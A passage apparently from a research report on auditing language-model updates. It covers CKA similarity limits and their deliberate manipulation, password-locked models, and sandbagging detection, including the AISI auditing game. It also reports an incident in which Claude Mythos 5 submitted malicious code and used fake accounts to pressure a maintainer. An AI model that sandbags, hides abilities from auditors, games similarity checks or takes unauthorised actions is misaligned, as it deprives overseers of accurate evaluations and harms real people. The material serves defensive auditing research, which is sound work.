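A low score can have simpler causes, however. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's activations and shifted one group of points away from the rest. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted points with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one of the tens of thousands of points far enough also made CKA fall steeply.

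Neither a high score nor a low one shows whether two versions have the same abilities. A high score is still more informative, because Yamins and Nayebi prove that when CKA is nearly perfect, the two sets of activations nearly coincide after a rotation and a rescaling. But they can still differ by a new feature. In the worked example, a new feature with about 1% of the layer's variance corresponds to a CKA only 0.00005 below a perfect score.

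The guarantee also covers only the layer and inputs the auditor tested. If the certified version merely suppressed its virology knowledge, an update could change how later layers use that knowledge and leave earlier layers unchanged. The earlier layers would then score 1 because both versions contain the knowledge.

### What the choice of inputs decides

A virology feature may be inactive on text about refunds and delivery dates, in which case its variance is zero and it contributes nothing to the score. Adding a few virology questions barely changes the score. Suppose the new feature in the worked example has a variance of 100 on virology questions and is zero on everything else. If one input in a thousand is a virology question, the feature's overall variance is 0.1 and CKA is 0.9999995.

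Collecting more customer-service text makes the similarity score more precise but not more relevant. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the score also converges on an unrepresentative set of inputs, but to the value for a different task.

Activations on familiar inputs carry some information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Ding and colleagues compared 100 BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on a set designed to defeat a common shortcut. The rank correlation between the models' CKA distance on ordinary sentences and their difference in accuracy on the difficult set was 0.46. In a second group of models,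 which also differed in their original training, the correlation was only 0.23 for sentences with antonyms and 0.12 for sentences with numbers. Correlations for the other measures were also weak at best in this second group, so the auditor cannot count on customer-service text to reveal a change in virology.

Switching to virology questions creates a different problem, because specialist questions are scarce and CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared unrelated tables of random numbers. As they added columns to one table while keeping the number of inputs at 1,024, the standard CKA score rose, while a bias-corrected version stayed at about zero.

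Two unrelated layers with d neurons each, compared on n inputs, have a similarity score of approximately d/(d + n + 1). With 4,096 neurons, two layers of pure noise would score about 0.93 on 300 virology questions and about 0.29 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but a raw score of 0.93 on 300 questions is still weak evidence of similarity.

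Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that this inflation grows with a layer's width relative to the number of inputs, and that it persists even when the two models have something in common. They also show that scores are inflated when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, so some will score well by chance. An auditor comparing two versions of the same model can avoid this by comparing matching layers and reporting the lowest score.

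### Repairs

Bias correction removes the inflation caused by having few inputs. Gröger and colleagues offer a more general method that works with any similarity score. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of one model's activation table, so that each input's activations in one model are paired with a different input's activations in the other, and record the resulting chance scores. They then set any original score below a high percentile of these chance scores to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match remains 1.

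Applying this correction to earlier claims that large models are converging on similar representations removed most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA. But zero on the corrected scale means "no relationship", and a model and its own fine-tune are already known to be related. Neither correction changes the weighting by variance, so with plenty of inputs the score in the worked example would still be about 0.99995 despite the new feature.

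Restored knowledge is more likely to show up as variance when the inputs come from the removed domain. The auditor should report the similarity score for these inputs separately, since averaging it with customer-service text would dilute it again. The score can still miss a feature that activates only when a trigger is present. A drop in the score also doesn't prove that knowledge was restored, because the update may only have changed how the model refuses virology questions.

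The auditor can also calibrate the score against updates known to be harmless. Suppose 19 such updates have been fully assessed, and the new update scores lower than all of them. A harmless update of the same kind would score lowest only one time in 20, so the result is a good reason to investigate further. If the new update doesn't score lowest, that is weaker evidence that it is harmless, because learning a new tone of voice may lower the score more than regaining virology knowledge does. The 19 full assessments also take a lot of work, which a comparison test is supposed to avoid.

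Harmless updates show how often the test raises a false alarm, but not whether it can detect a harmful update. Ding and colleagues propose a "counter-audit", which tries an auditing tool on models already known to differ, such as models with backdoors. For the virology certificate, the auditor could run the score on a copy of the certified version that has been deliberately retrained to recover its knowledge of the subject. If the copy scores within the harmless range, the score cannot support the certificate. If it scores below that range, the test can detect this way of restoring the knowledge, but other ways might affect the score differently.

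Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures together. Some evidence favors alternatives to CKA. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026), CKA predicted how much accuracy a network lost when one layer was reset, but less well than disagreement between activations or divergence between outputs did. However, no measure is a safe default. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes comparisons in which none consistently performed best. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, so an auditor cannot learn what changed even from a well-calibrated score of 0.98. To find out, the auditor needs model diffing, some forms of which turn activation differences into readable words.

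### Deliberate manipulation

Davari and colleagues also showed that people can largely choose a network's CKA scores with little effect on its accuracy. They altered an image classifier that was 85.9% accurate so that its layers all had high CKA scores with each other, and made another version whose layers had low scores. Both versions were between 85.4% and 85.5% accurate. They also made the grid of scores between layers form pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, while accuracy stayed at or above 85.3%.

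*Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, presented at a machine learning safety workshop, urges particular caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled. An auditor is in this position when the developer may be dishonest.

None of these studies tested deliberate manipulation of a similarity score in a safety audit of a language model. The experiments by Davari and colleagues come closest, but they used image networks and compared layers within one network, not a certified version with its update. They also preserved an existing ability, whereas a dishonest developer would have to restore one while keeping the score high on virology questions the developer might never have seen. That could be harder, but none of these studies measured how much harder. Until someone does, an auditor who suspects dishonesty should choose the layers and inputs only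 after receiving the update, and should test the updated version's virology ability directly even when the score is close to 1.

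## Experiments on capabilities locked behind a password

A direct test of the updated version's virology ability also has a weakness, because a low score could mean that the ability was removed or only suppressed. To find out which tests can distinguish the two, researchers take a capable model and hide one of its abilities on purpose, so that they already know the ability is suppressed.

These experiments usually rely on a password-locked model, which researchers train to perform well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. The model's score with the password is the ground truth for how much ability it has, so researchers can judge any other method by how much of that ability it brings out without the password. If a model scores 80% with the password and 30% without it, a method that reaches 70% has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80% of the gap.

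*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. Success with a prompt that contains a French dictionary, for example, is weak evidence that a model can translate French. A password contains no information about the task, so any ability it brings out was already in the model.

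### How many examples it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam, and explaining the mistake in a faulty program. Without the password, each model imitated the answers of a weaker model, which had 1 billion parameters for three of the tasks. An auditor who saw only those answers could easily mistake the locked model for a weak one.

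The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (worked examples of good answers) without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a whole program or solution carries more information than a letter and is harder for the model to memorise.

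Poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden capability. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, they ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. An auditor whose virology demonstrations contain mistakes could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

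Training on one locked skill often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics completely unlocked the other branches, although transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. Demonstrations from subjects that weren't locked were not very effective, so demonstrations on general biology may fail to bring out virology knowledge if only virology is locked.

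Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can grade answers. The model tries many answers, and training favours the ones graded as correct. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes, but only when the locked model already gave a good answer some of the time. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model and gave too few correct answers for training to reinforce.

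### Locks that some methods fail to open

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, in which additional training disrupts the model's internal representations whenever the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, failed; for code, only fine-tuning worked.

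Later tests on the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released gave more mixed results. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on four Mistral models, two password-locked and two circuit-broken. "Base" models are trained only on general text, while "instruct" models are also trained to follow instructions.

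| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training small adjustments to selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

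On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. This seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues, though part of the difference may be because Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from MMLU, whereas the locks covered hazardous knowledge. In any case, an auditor should try prompting, which takes little compute, before training anything, and should not treat one failed fine-tune as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

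### Adding noise to the weights

In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. The tester makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures its score again. These changes usually make an ordinary model worse. In a sandbagging model, they may disrupt whatever holds the score down before they do much damage to the ability, so the score can rise.

The test has performed poorly on models trained to lock capabilities behind a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tried it on two such models with 70 billion parameters each. The study divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. At those ratios, a model that scores 50% without noise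 would reach about 55% and 52%, respectively. Models that were only instructed to underperform typically doubled their scores.

Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven of their password-locked models. Niyigaba and colleagues also had more success with instructions than with trained locks, though not every time. Noise raised the MMLU score of one 32-billion-parameter model by 29 points but slightly lowered that of a 20-billion-parameter model. A large rise would be a reason to investigate an update, but an auditor who sees no rise has learned almost nothing about whether the model has the knowledge.

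### Finding the suppression inside the model

Several studies in 2026 lifted the suppression by editing a model's activations while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Le and colleagues recorded a model's activations with and without the password, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. If h is an activation, the product h·v measures how far it lies along that direction. Their edit replaces this one coordinate with t, its average value when the password is present:

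h → h − (h·v)v + tv

The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Among the models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two Mistral models but only 44% in a Gemma model.

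These locks release sharply once an edit passes a threshold, which may explain why simple steering failed. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the coordinate was −28 when the model was locked and 68 with the password. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the coordinate about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the coordinate to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the gap.

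In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied where in the model such an edit has to go. They propose that the early layers encode whether to underperform, and that a later layer uses this information to determine the answer. An edit should therefore work only after the last layer that encodes the information and before the answer is determined. In one 32-layer Llama model, it worked between layers 11 and 19.

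Editing a single layer restored most of the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed in all 15 circuit-broken models, where many layers suppress the ability. A second method restored the ability in those models by inserting the internal states that the password would have produced. States produced by a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, but an auditor would still have to guess the format.

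Both methods need a condition in which the model performs honestly, which an auditor who suspects a lock usually doesn't have. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method needs access to the model's internals and a few questions with correct answers. It looks for one vector that pushes the model towards the correct answers on all of them, then uses that vector to build the edit. With 40 questions, average accuracy across six locked models rose from 5% to 85% on new school-science questions. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions reached 88%, and the models scored 92% when answering honestly.

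Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They mapped which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it was told to underperform, then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered some of the lost ability in all four models they tested, which had 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models' accuracy when answering honestly fell by at most 1.25 points.

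These edits could also reduce the need for hazardous test material. Le and colleagues found that a direction learned from school-science questions also brought out hidden answers on WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. But different kinds of lock had different directions, so an auditor can't expect a direction learned from a practice lock to open one that a developer made in another way.

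### Comparing how fast two versions relearn

To use fine-tuning as a comparison test, the auditor gives both versions the same brief virology training, tests them at several points during it on questions not included in the training, and compares their learning curves.

*Activation Flow* includes measurements of how quickly a hidden ability returns. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three password-locked models on small sets of school-science questions, with these results on new questions:

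| Model | Before training | 4 examples | 10 examples | 40 examples | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 77% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 57% | 82% | 91% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 91% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the locked models were systematically choosing wrong answers. This may make them easier to unlock than models that imitate a weaker model, which could explain why unlocking MMLU performance took hundreds of examples in the earlier study.

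The next table uses invented numbers to show what the virology auditor might see. The control is a similar model that never learned virology, because its developer filtered the subject out of its training data.

| Virology examples used in training | Certified version | Updated version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| 5 | 28% | 60% | 29% |
| 50 | 38% | 66% | 40% |
| 500 | 60% | 72% | 61% |

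Before training, the two versions score about the same, so an auditor who compared only their scores would pass the update. But the certified version needs 500 training examples to reach 60%, while the updated version needs five.

Five examples are too few to have taught the updated model the subject. Suppose the test has 300 questions with four options each. A model that has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + 0.25(1 − k), so a score of 60% means that k is about 47%, or 140 questions. Five examples about other facts can't contain those answers, but they can train the model to attempt the questions and use knowledge it already has.

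The auditor also has to rule out the possibility that the test can be guessed from its wording, or that the examples taught the model only the answer format. In either case, the control should improve quickly too. One demonstration did raise the score of a model that was hiding nothing by 10 points in one of Taylor and colleagues' tests. In the invented example, the control learns as slowly as the certified version, so the fast rise probably comes from virology knowledge in the updated version.

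A suitable control may be hard to find, because few developers train a second large model with a given subject left out of its data. A smaller filtered model would give a less precise comparison. The auditor can also teach both versions made-up facts. If the updated version learns these much faster as well, the customer-service training may have made it a faster learner in general.

A sensible rule would be to fail any version that learns much faster than the control, whether or not the other version does the same. If the auditor only compares the two versions and both reach 60% after five examples, the curves match and the update passes. But the certified version probably had the knowledge all along, in which case the original certificate was wrong.

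One training run per version is not enough. The 70% for Mistral-7B after 40 examples is an average over two sets of examples, with a standard error of 23 percentage points. The auditor should repeat the training with different examples, use the same sets for both versions, and report both the best result and the average. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by going over the same few examples many times, so an auditor who makes too few passes may miss a hidden ability.

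### What limits the relearning test

In practice, the auditor needs either both sets of weights for this test or a developer willing to run the training under supervision, because a public fine-tuning service may reject virology examples as hazardous.

Real hidden capabilities may also be harder to bring out than planted ones. Researchers usually add a password lock to a finished model with a short round of fine-tuning, and another short round can undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the effect of locking models earlier, using very small models trained on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their locked models had recently practised the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill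 hidden for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about models that underperform because of their own goals.

A dishonest developer could also try to make an update resist further training, which the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues did not cover. Slow learning is therefore weaker evidence that a capability is absent than fast learning is that it is present. The certified version may also resist training, because some removal methods work partly by making a subject harder to relearn. If it learns virology far more slowly than the control, that may be the reason, rather than it lacking knowledge of the subject.

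The test also provides little evidence of how the knowledge got there. A fast curve could come from an update that hides virology knowledge behind a trigger, or from an ordinary update that accidentally restores some of it. In either case, the auditor has good reason to withhold approval and repeat the full virology assessment.

The training material may be dangerous. Good demonstrations of hazardous virology are instructions that nobody should circulate, and few people are qualified to write them. Multiple-choice questions reveal less, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of them for MMLU. Reinforcement learning avoids written demonstrations but still needs expert graders, who would have to read whatever the model produces. If the test succeeds, the auditor also has a copy of the model that answers virology questions openly and must be kept secure until it is deleted.

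## Audits of models that underperform only when tested

Test questions are often recognizable. They often have lettered options, follow the wording of a public benchmark or require the answer in a fixed format, and some are explicitly labeled as part of an audit. People who ask a customer-service assistant about a refund rarely write like that, so a model can learn to treat the two kinds of text differently.

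Suppose the update restores the virology knowledge, but the updated version answers badly whenever a question looks like part of a test. The auditor asks both versions 300 virology questions in exam form, then the same 300 worded as customer messages. A grader matches each free-text reply to one of the four original options, so guessing still scores about 25%. With invented numbers, the results might be:

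| Version | Exam form | Customer message |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 27% | 26% |
| Updated | 28% | 58% |

An auditor who runs only the exam sees the score change by one point and passes the update. Sampled customer traffic wouldn't reveal the knowledge either, because it rarely involves virology. Yet any user can get the knowledge by asking in an ordinary way. The trigger here is a question that looks like a test, and it turns the ability off rather than on, so the auditor can find the ability by asking questions that don't look like an exam, without searching for a secret trigger.

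With 300 questions in each form, a gap of up to about 7 points between the forms could be due to chance. Rewording can also make questions easier or harder for any model, and the certified version's gap is a rough measure of that effect. If both versions do much better on customer messages, the certified version may have only suppressed the knowledge, unless a model that never learned virology shows the same gap.

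### Where the underperformance comes from

A dishonest developer can train a model to do badly on anything that resembles a test. The model can then fail without reasoning about when to, so its written reasoning may contain nothing suspicious.

The same behaviour can arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues say possible causes include shallow unlearning and training that stops a model from openly refusing requests but leaves it quietly underperforming. A team that tried to remove virology knowledge might only have taught the model to fail questions in the format used for training. Question format also mattered for the small Qwen model described earlier, which withheld most open-ended answers but not multiple-choice ones.

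A model could also choose to underperform. It would have to recognise the test, conclude that a low score served some goal, and make mistakes that looked natural. Bloom and Cooney, in *White Box Control at UK AISI*, expect that current models would have to work out some of this in their written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it.

The virology certificate is wrong in all of these cases, but the auditor should respond differently to each. If the cause was an accident, the developer can redo the removal. If the developer deliberately trained the model to underperform, the auditor has reason to doubt everything else the developer has submitted. If the model chose to underperform, it may be deceptive in other ways too, which is why AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* treats detection as worthwhile even when testers can restore the hidden ability without it.

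### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues had one team conceal underperformance from another to study how well auditors can find it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic published the results of this auditing game in December 2025.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of them password-locked and three harmless. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

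Each underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it. The harmless models could score at most 5 points below the models they came from, but the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the blue team. The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
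|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three harmless ones, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. The percentages the team gave probably overstate its confidence, because it had to give every underperforming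 model at least 90% to win.

### What each method contributed

Reading transcripts revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar, which closely imitated a weaker model's mistakes. It also made harmless models look suspicious. An automated reader took Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as a sign that it was aiming for a plausible score. The team distrusted Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, and they expected a larger model to do better. Yew was actually a copy of the team's small trusted reference model, with extra layers that did nothing.

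Prompting misled the team most. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, to look for surprising improvements. Many harmless models improved as much as the underperforming ones, and Cedar improved less than the trusted reference. An 8-point rise on hacking challenges correctly pointed to Oak, but prompting also raised many false alarms.

Asking the models directly was no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026), a later study of lie detection, asked some of the game's models and some ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Cedar denied having a password lock, while an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly admitted to three kinds of underperformance and an 8-billion-parameter one to six.

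Activation probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. The blue team trained them on activations from models it had told to act as honest or dishonest characters, then used them to look for signs of dishonesty during the tests. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the probes for Oak didn't work at all. The team couldn't tell how far to trust the method, so it gave it little weight.

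Earlier results had made probes look more promising. Bloom and Cooney's team told a 70-billion-parameter model to do badly on hacking challenges. Probes separated its deliberate failures from honest runs with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second model that read the transcripts scored 0.74. The probes were less reliable when the team trained models to underperform instead of instructing them to.

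Training was the most useful method. For each task it tested, the blue team fine-tuned a model on one correct demonstration. This exposed Cedar by raising its scores above the level its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. After the game, when the researchers knew which model was which, training on a single demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. The rise was evidence that Oak could do better, but it was larger than the ability Oak had been hiding.

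Training on other tasks worked only for Cedar, the model that underperformed broadly. Training on a demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. The same approach recovered almost nothing from Oak. Training the models to comply with harmful requests improved neither.

Some harmless models improved with training too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. Nearly every model learned to win at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the moves in the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove underperformance than to detect it, and recommend that developers train models on the tested task before measuring dangerous abilities.

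That advice suits the virology auditor, who mainly needs to know what the updated version can do. The auditor can also give both versions the same training and compare the results, whereas the rules barred the blue team from comparing a model with its original. Comparing ordinary test scores would help less. It would have shown a drop for Cedar, which scored well below its capable original, but the certified version already scores near chance on virology, so an updated version that hides the knowledge shows no drop.

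The authors acknowledge several limits to these findings. The results can't give a detection rate, because both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, the whole project used only ten models (including five in an easier trial game), and there was only one blue team. The red team also planted the behaviour directly. As with other password locks, this may make the behaviour easier to remove than real sandbagging, but it may also make it harder to notice, because the model never has to reason about it. The tasks also all had clear right answers.

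### Detectors that need only the model's answers

Several methods from 2026 look for unnatural patterns in a model's mistakes, so they work for auditors who can only send queries.

One audit method is to change the order of the answer options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models that were told to underperform on 2,000 exam questions with ten options each. Only an 8-billion-parameter Llama model clearly did so, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose option E for 51% of the questions, and still chose E for 50% after Cacioli moved every answer to a different letter.

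The model therefore scored 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. A model that lacks the knowledge should spread its guesses more evenly, though ordinary models also somewhat prefer certain letters. Cacioli did not measure how often the check would flag an honest model, and expects a more capable model to choose wrong answers by their content, which would leave no such pattern.

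Models trained to underperform can also favour one answer letter. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, trained models to reach chosen scores below their real ability. On multiple-choice questions, up to 97% of the new errors fell on a single letter, while no naturally weaker model they examined gave any letter more than 30% of the time. Correcting for the average bias towards that letter recovered 52–59% of the lost accuracy, so an auditor who can see answer probabilities could use the correction to estimate a model's hidden ability. On tool-calling tasks, however, the main models' mistakes looked much like those of a weaker model. Someone who knows about the letter check can also defeat it.

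Gan and colleagues also found that a capable model has trouble underperforming by a set amount when it is only instructed to do so. Claude Opus 5 normally answered 97% of the questions correctly. When asked to score at 60% of its ability, it still got 98%, and when asked for 20%, it got 1%. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 1% shows that the model could identify the correct answers and avoided them. An auditor should therefore be as alarmed by a virology score far below chance as by a high one.

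*Same Question, Different Lies* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) checks for sandbagging by asking each question in several wordings and averaging how far apart the answers are in meaning. Lin and colleagues reason that a model without the knowledge fails in much the same way each time, whereas a model feigning ignorance has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices don't match. The method, called Cross-Context Consistency, needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's internals.

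In a companion paper, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the method caught 67% of sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones. If those rates applied to whole updates and one update in a hundred were sandbagging, an auditor who checked 1,000 updates would catch about seven of the ten bad ones and wrongly flag about 50 good ones, so only about one in eight flagged updates would be bad. That is good enough for choosing which updates to examine further, but a pass would be weak evidence about any particular update.

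The companion paper also tested a lie detector that used numerical summaries of the answers' text. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise models instead of lies. When used to compare versions, a detector with this flaw might flag any update that changed the assistant's style. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a text-based detector caught a fixed sandbagging model but failed once they revised the model, and that activation probes flagged harmless fine-tunes.

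### Recognising a test and underperforming on it

A model can recognise that it is being tested and still perform as well as it can. Recognition and underperformance are easy to confuse in reports about current models, because recognition often appears in the model's written output, while testers can detect underperformance only by comparing results with the model's actual ability, which they may not know.

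*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines test recognition and deliberate failure separately in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A direction in the model's activations distinguished test-like prompts from ordinary ones with a score of about 0.81, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but it did not identify the deliberate failures. An auditor who finds such a direction in the updated virology model knows that the model can tell tests from ordinary prompts, but still has to measure whether it does worse on tests.

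AISI researchers also looked for signs of sandbagging in records of the institute's past tests, which covered many models and tasks. Bloom and Cooney report that the researchers found none, though some models showed awareness of being evaluated and some gave soft refusals, avoiding a task without openly declining it. The researchers were looking for overt signs, and the auditing game later showed that a model like Cedar may leave none. Cacioli cites 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which some advanced models strategically underperformed in constructed scenarios.

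An incident in July 2026 shows how unreliable a model's judgement about tests can be. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

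Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The model was working hard at its task, so this was not sandbagging, but it means that neither a model's belief that it is in a test nor its stated reasons reliably explain what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model thought the setting was simulated.

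Newer models behaved better in this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation. An auditor comparing two versions faces the same problem whenever the newer one is also better at spotting tests.

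Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't establish how often it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being evaluated than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so.

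A more direct approach is to change what the model believes about a test without changing the tasks. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers give a model harmless data-analysis questions with a note saying that they measure a dangerous ability, in this case falsifying research results. They then train the model on invented documents that make the note believable, and test it again. If the score falls, the model may be willing to underperform on any test it believes measures a dangerous ability. The training itself could also lower the score, so the experiment needs a comparison with equally long training on unrelated documents.

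### What a tester can vary

Format is the simplest thing to change. The virology auditor can ask for the same fact as a multiple-choice answer, a short reply, a correction to a faulty paragraph or a step in a longer task. *Playing dumb*, another LessWrong post, describes biosecurity questions that each have a formal and a casual version, and reports that the accuracy of advanced models instructed to sandbag differed by more than 50% between the two. Such instructions make a large gap easy to produce, so a smaller gap in a model without them would still deserve attention.

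The auditor should look at the best result across formats, because an average can hide a single format in which the model shows the knowledge. But the best of several scores is partly luck. If a model guesses on 300 four-option questions in each of eight formats, its best score will typically be about 29%, above the 25% expected by chance. To check for this, the auditor can run the certified version through the same formats and retest the best format with new questions.

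Auditors should vary the wording within each format as well, since a model may react to familiar benchmark phrases. With several wordings of each question, they can also check whether the model answers consistently, with little extra effort. Specialists should confirm that the rewording has not changed the right answer or given it away.

The apparent setting is harder to disguise. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) had identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. An auditor can reproduce the real assistant's setting, with its usual instructions, customer records and long conversations, and place the virology questions partway through. The auditor should do this on a private copy of the assistant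 so that no hazardous answer reaches a customer. Even then, the model may conclude that it is being tested.

Finally, the auditor can hold some questions back from the developer. This would expose an update that underperforms only on questions the developer has seen, because the model would score much higher on unseen questions than on published ones of equal difficulty. But unseen questions are not enough if they look like other tests. Cedar underperformed on most of the tasks in the auditing game, even though the red team never trained it on them. The auditor should therefore hold back the formats as well as the questions. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record everything the auditor asks, so the auditor should replace both the questions and the formats after use.

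## Experiments comparing the weights, activations and outputs of two versions

Even with fresh questions in unfamiliar formats, an auditor has to guess what to ask. Model diffing instead compares the two versions directly and, unlike CKA, usually produces words the auditor can read. If the customer-service update had restored virology knowledge, the auditor would hope to see "virus" near the top of a list that also includes customer-service words such as "refund" and "sorry".

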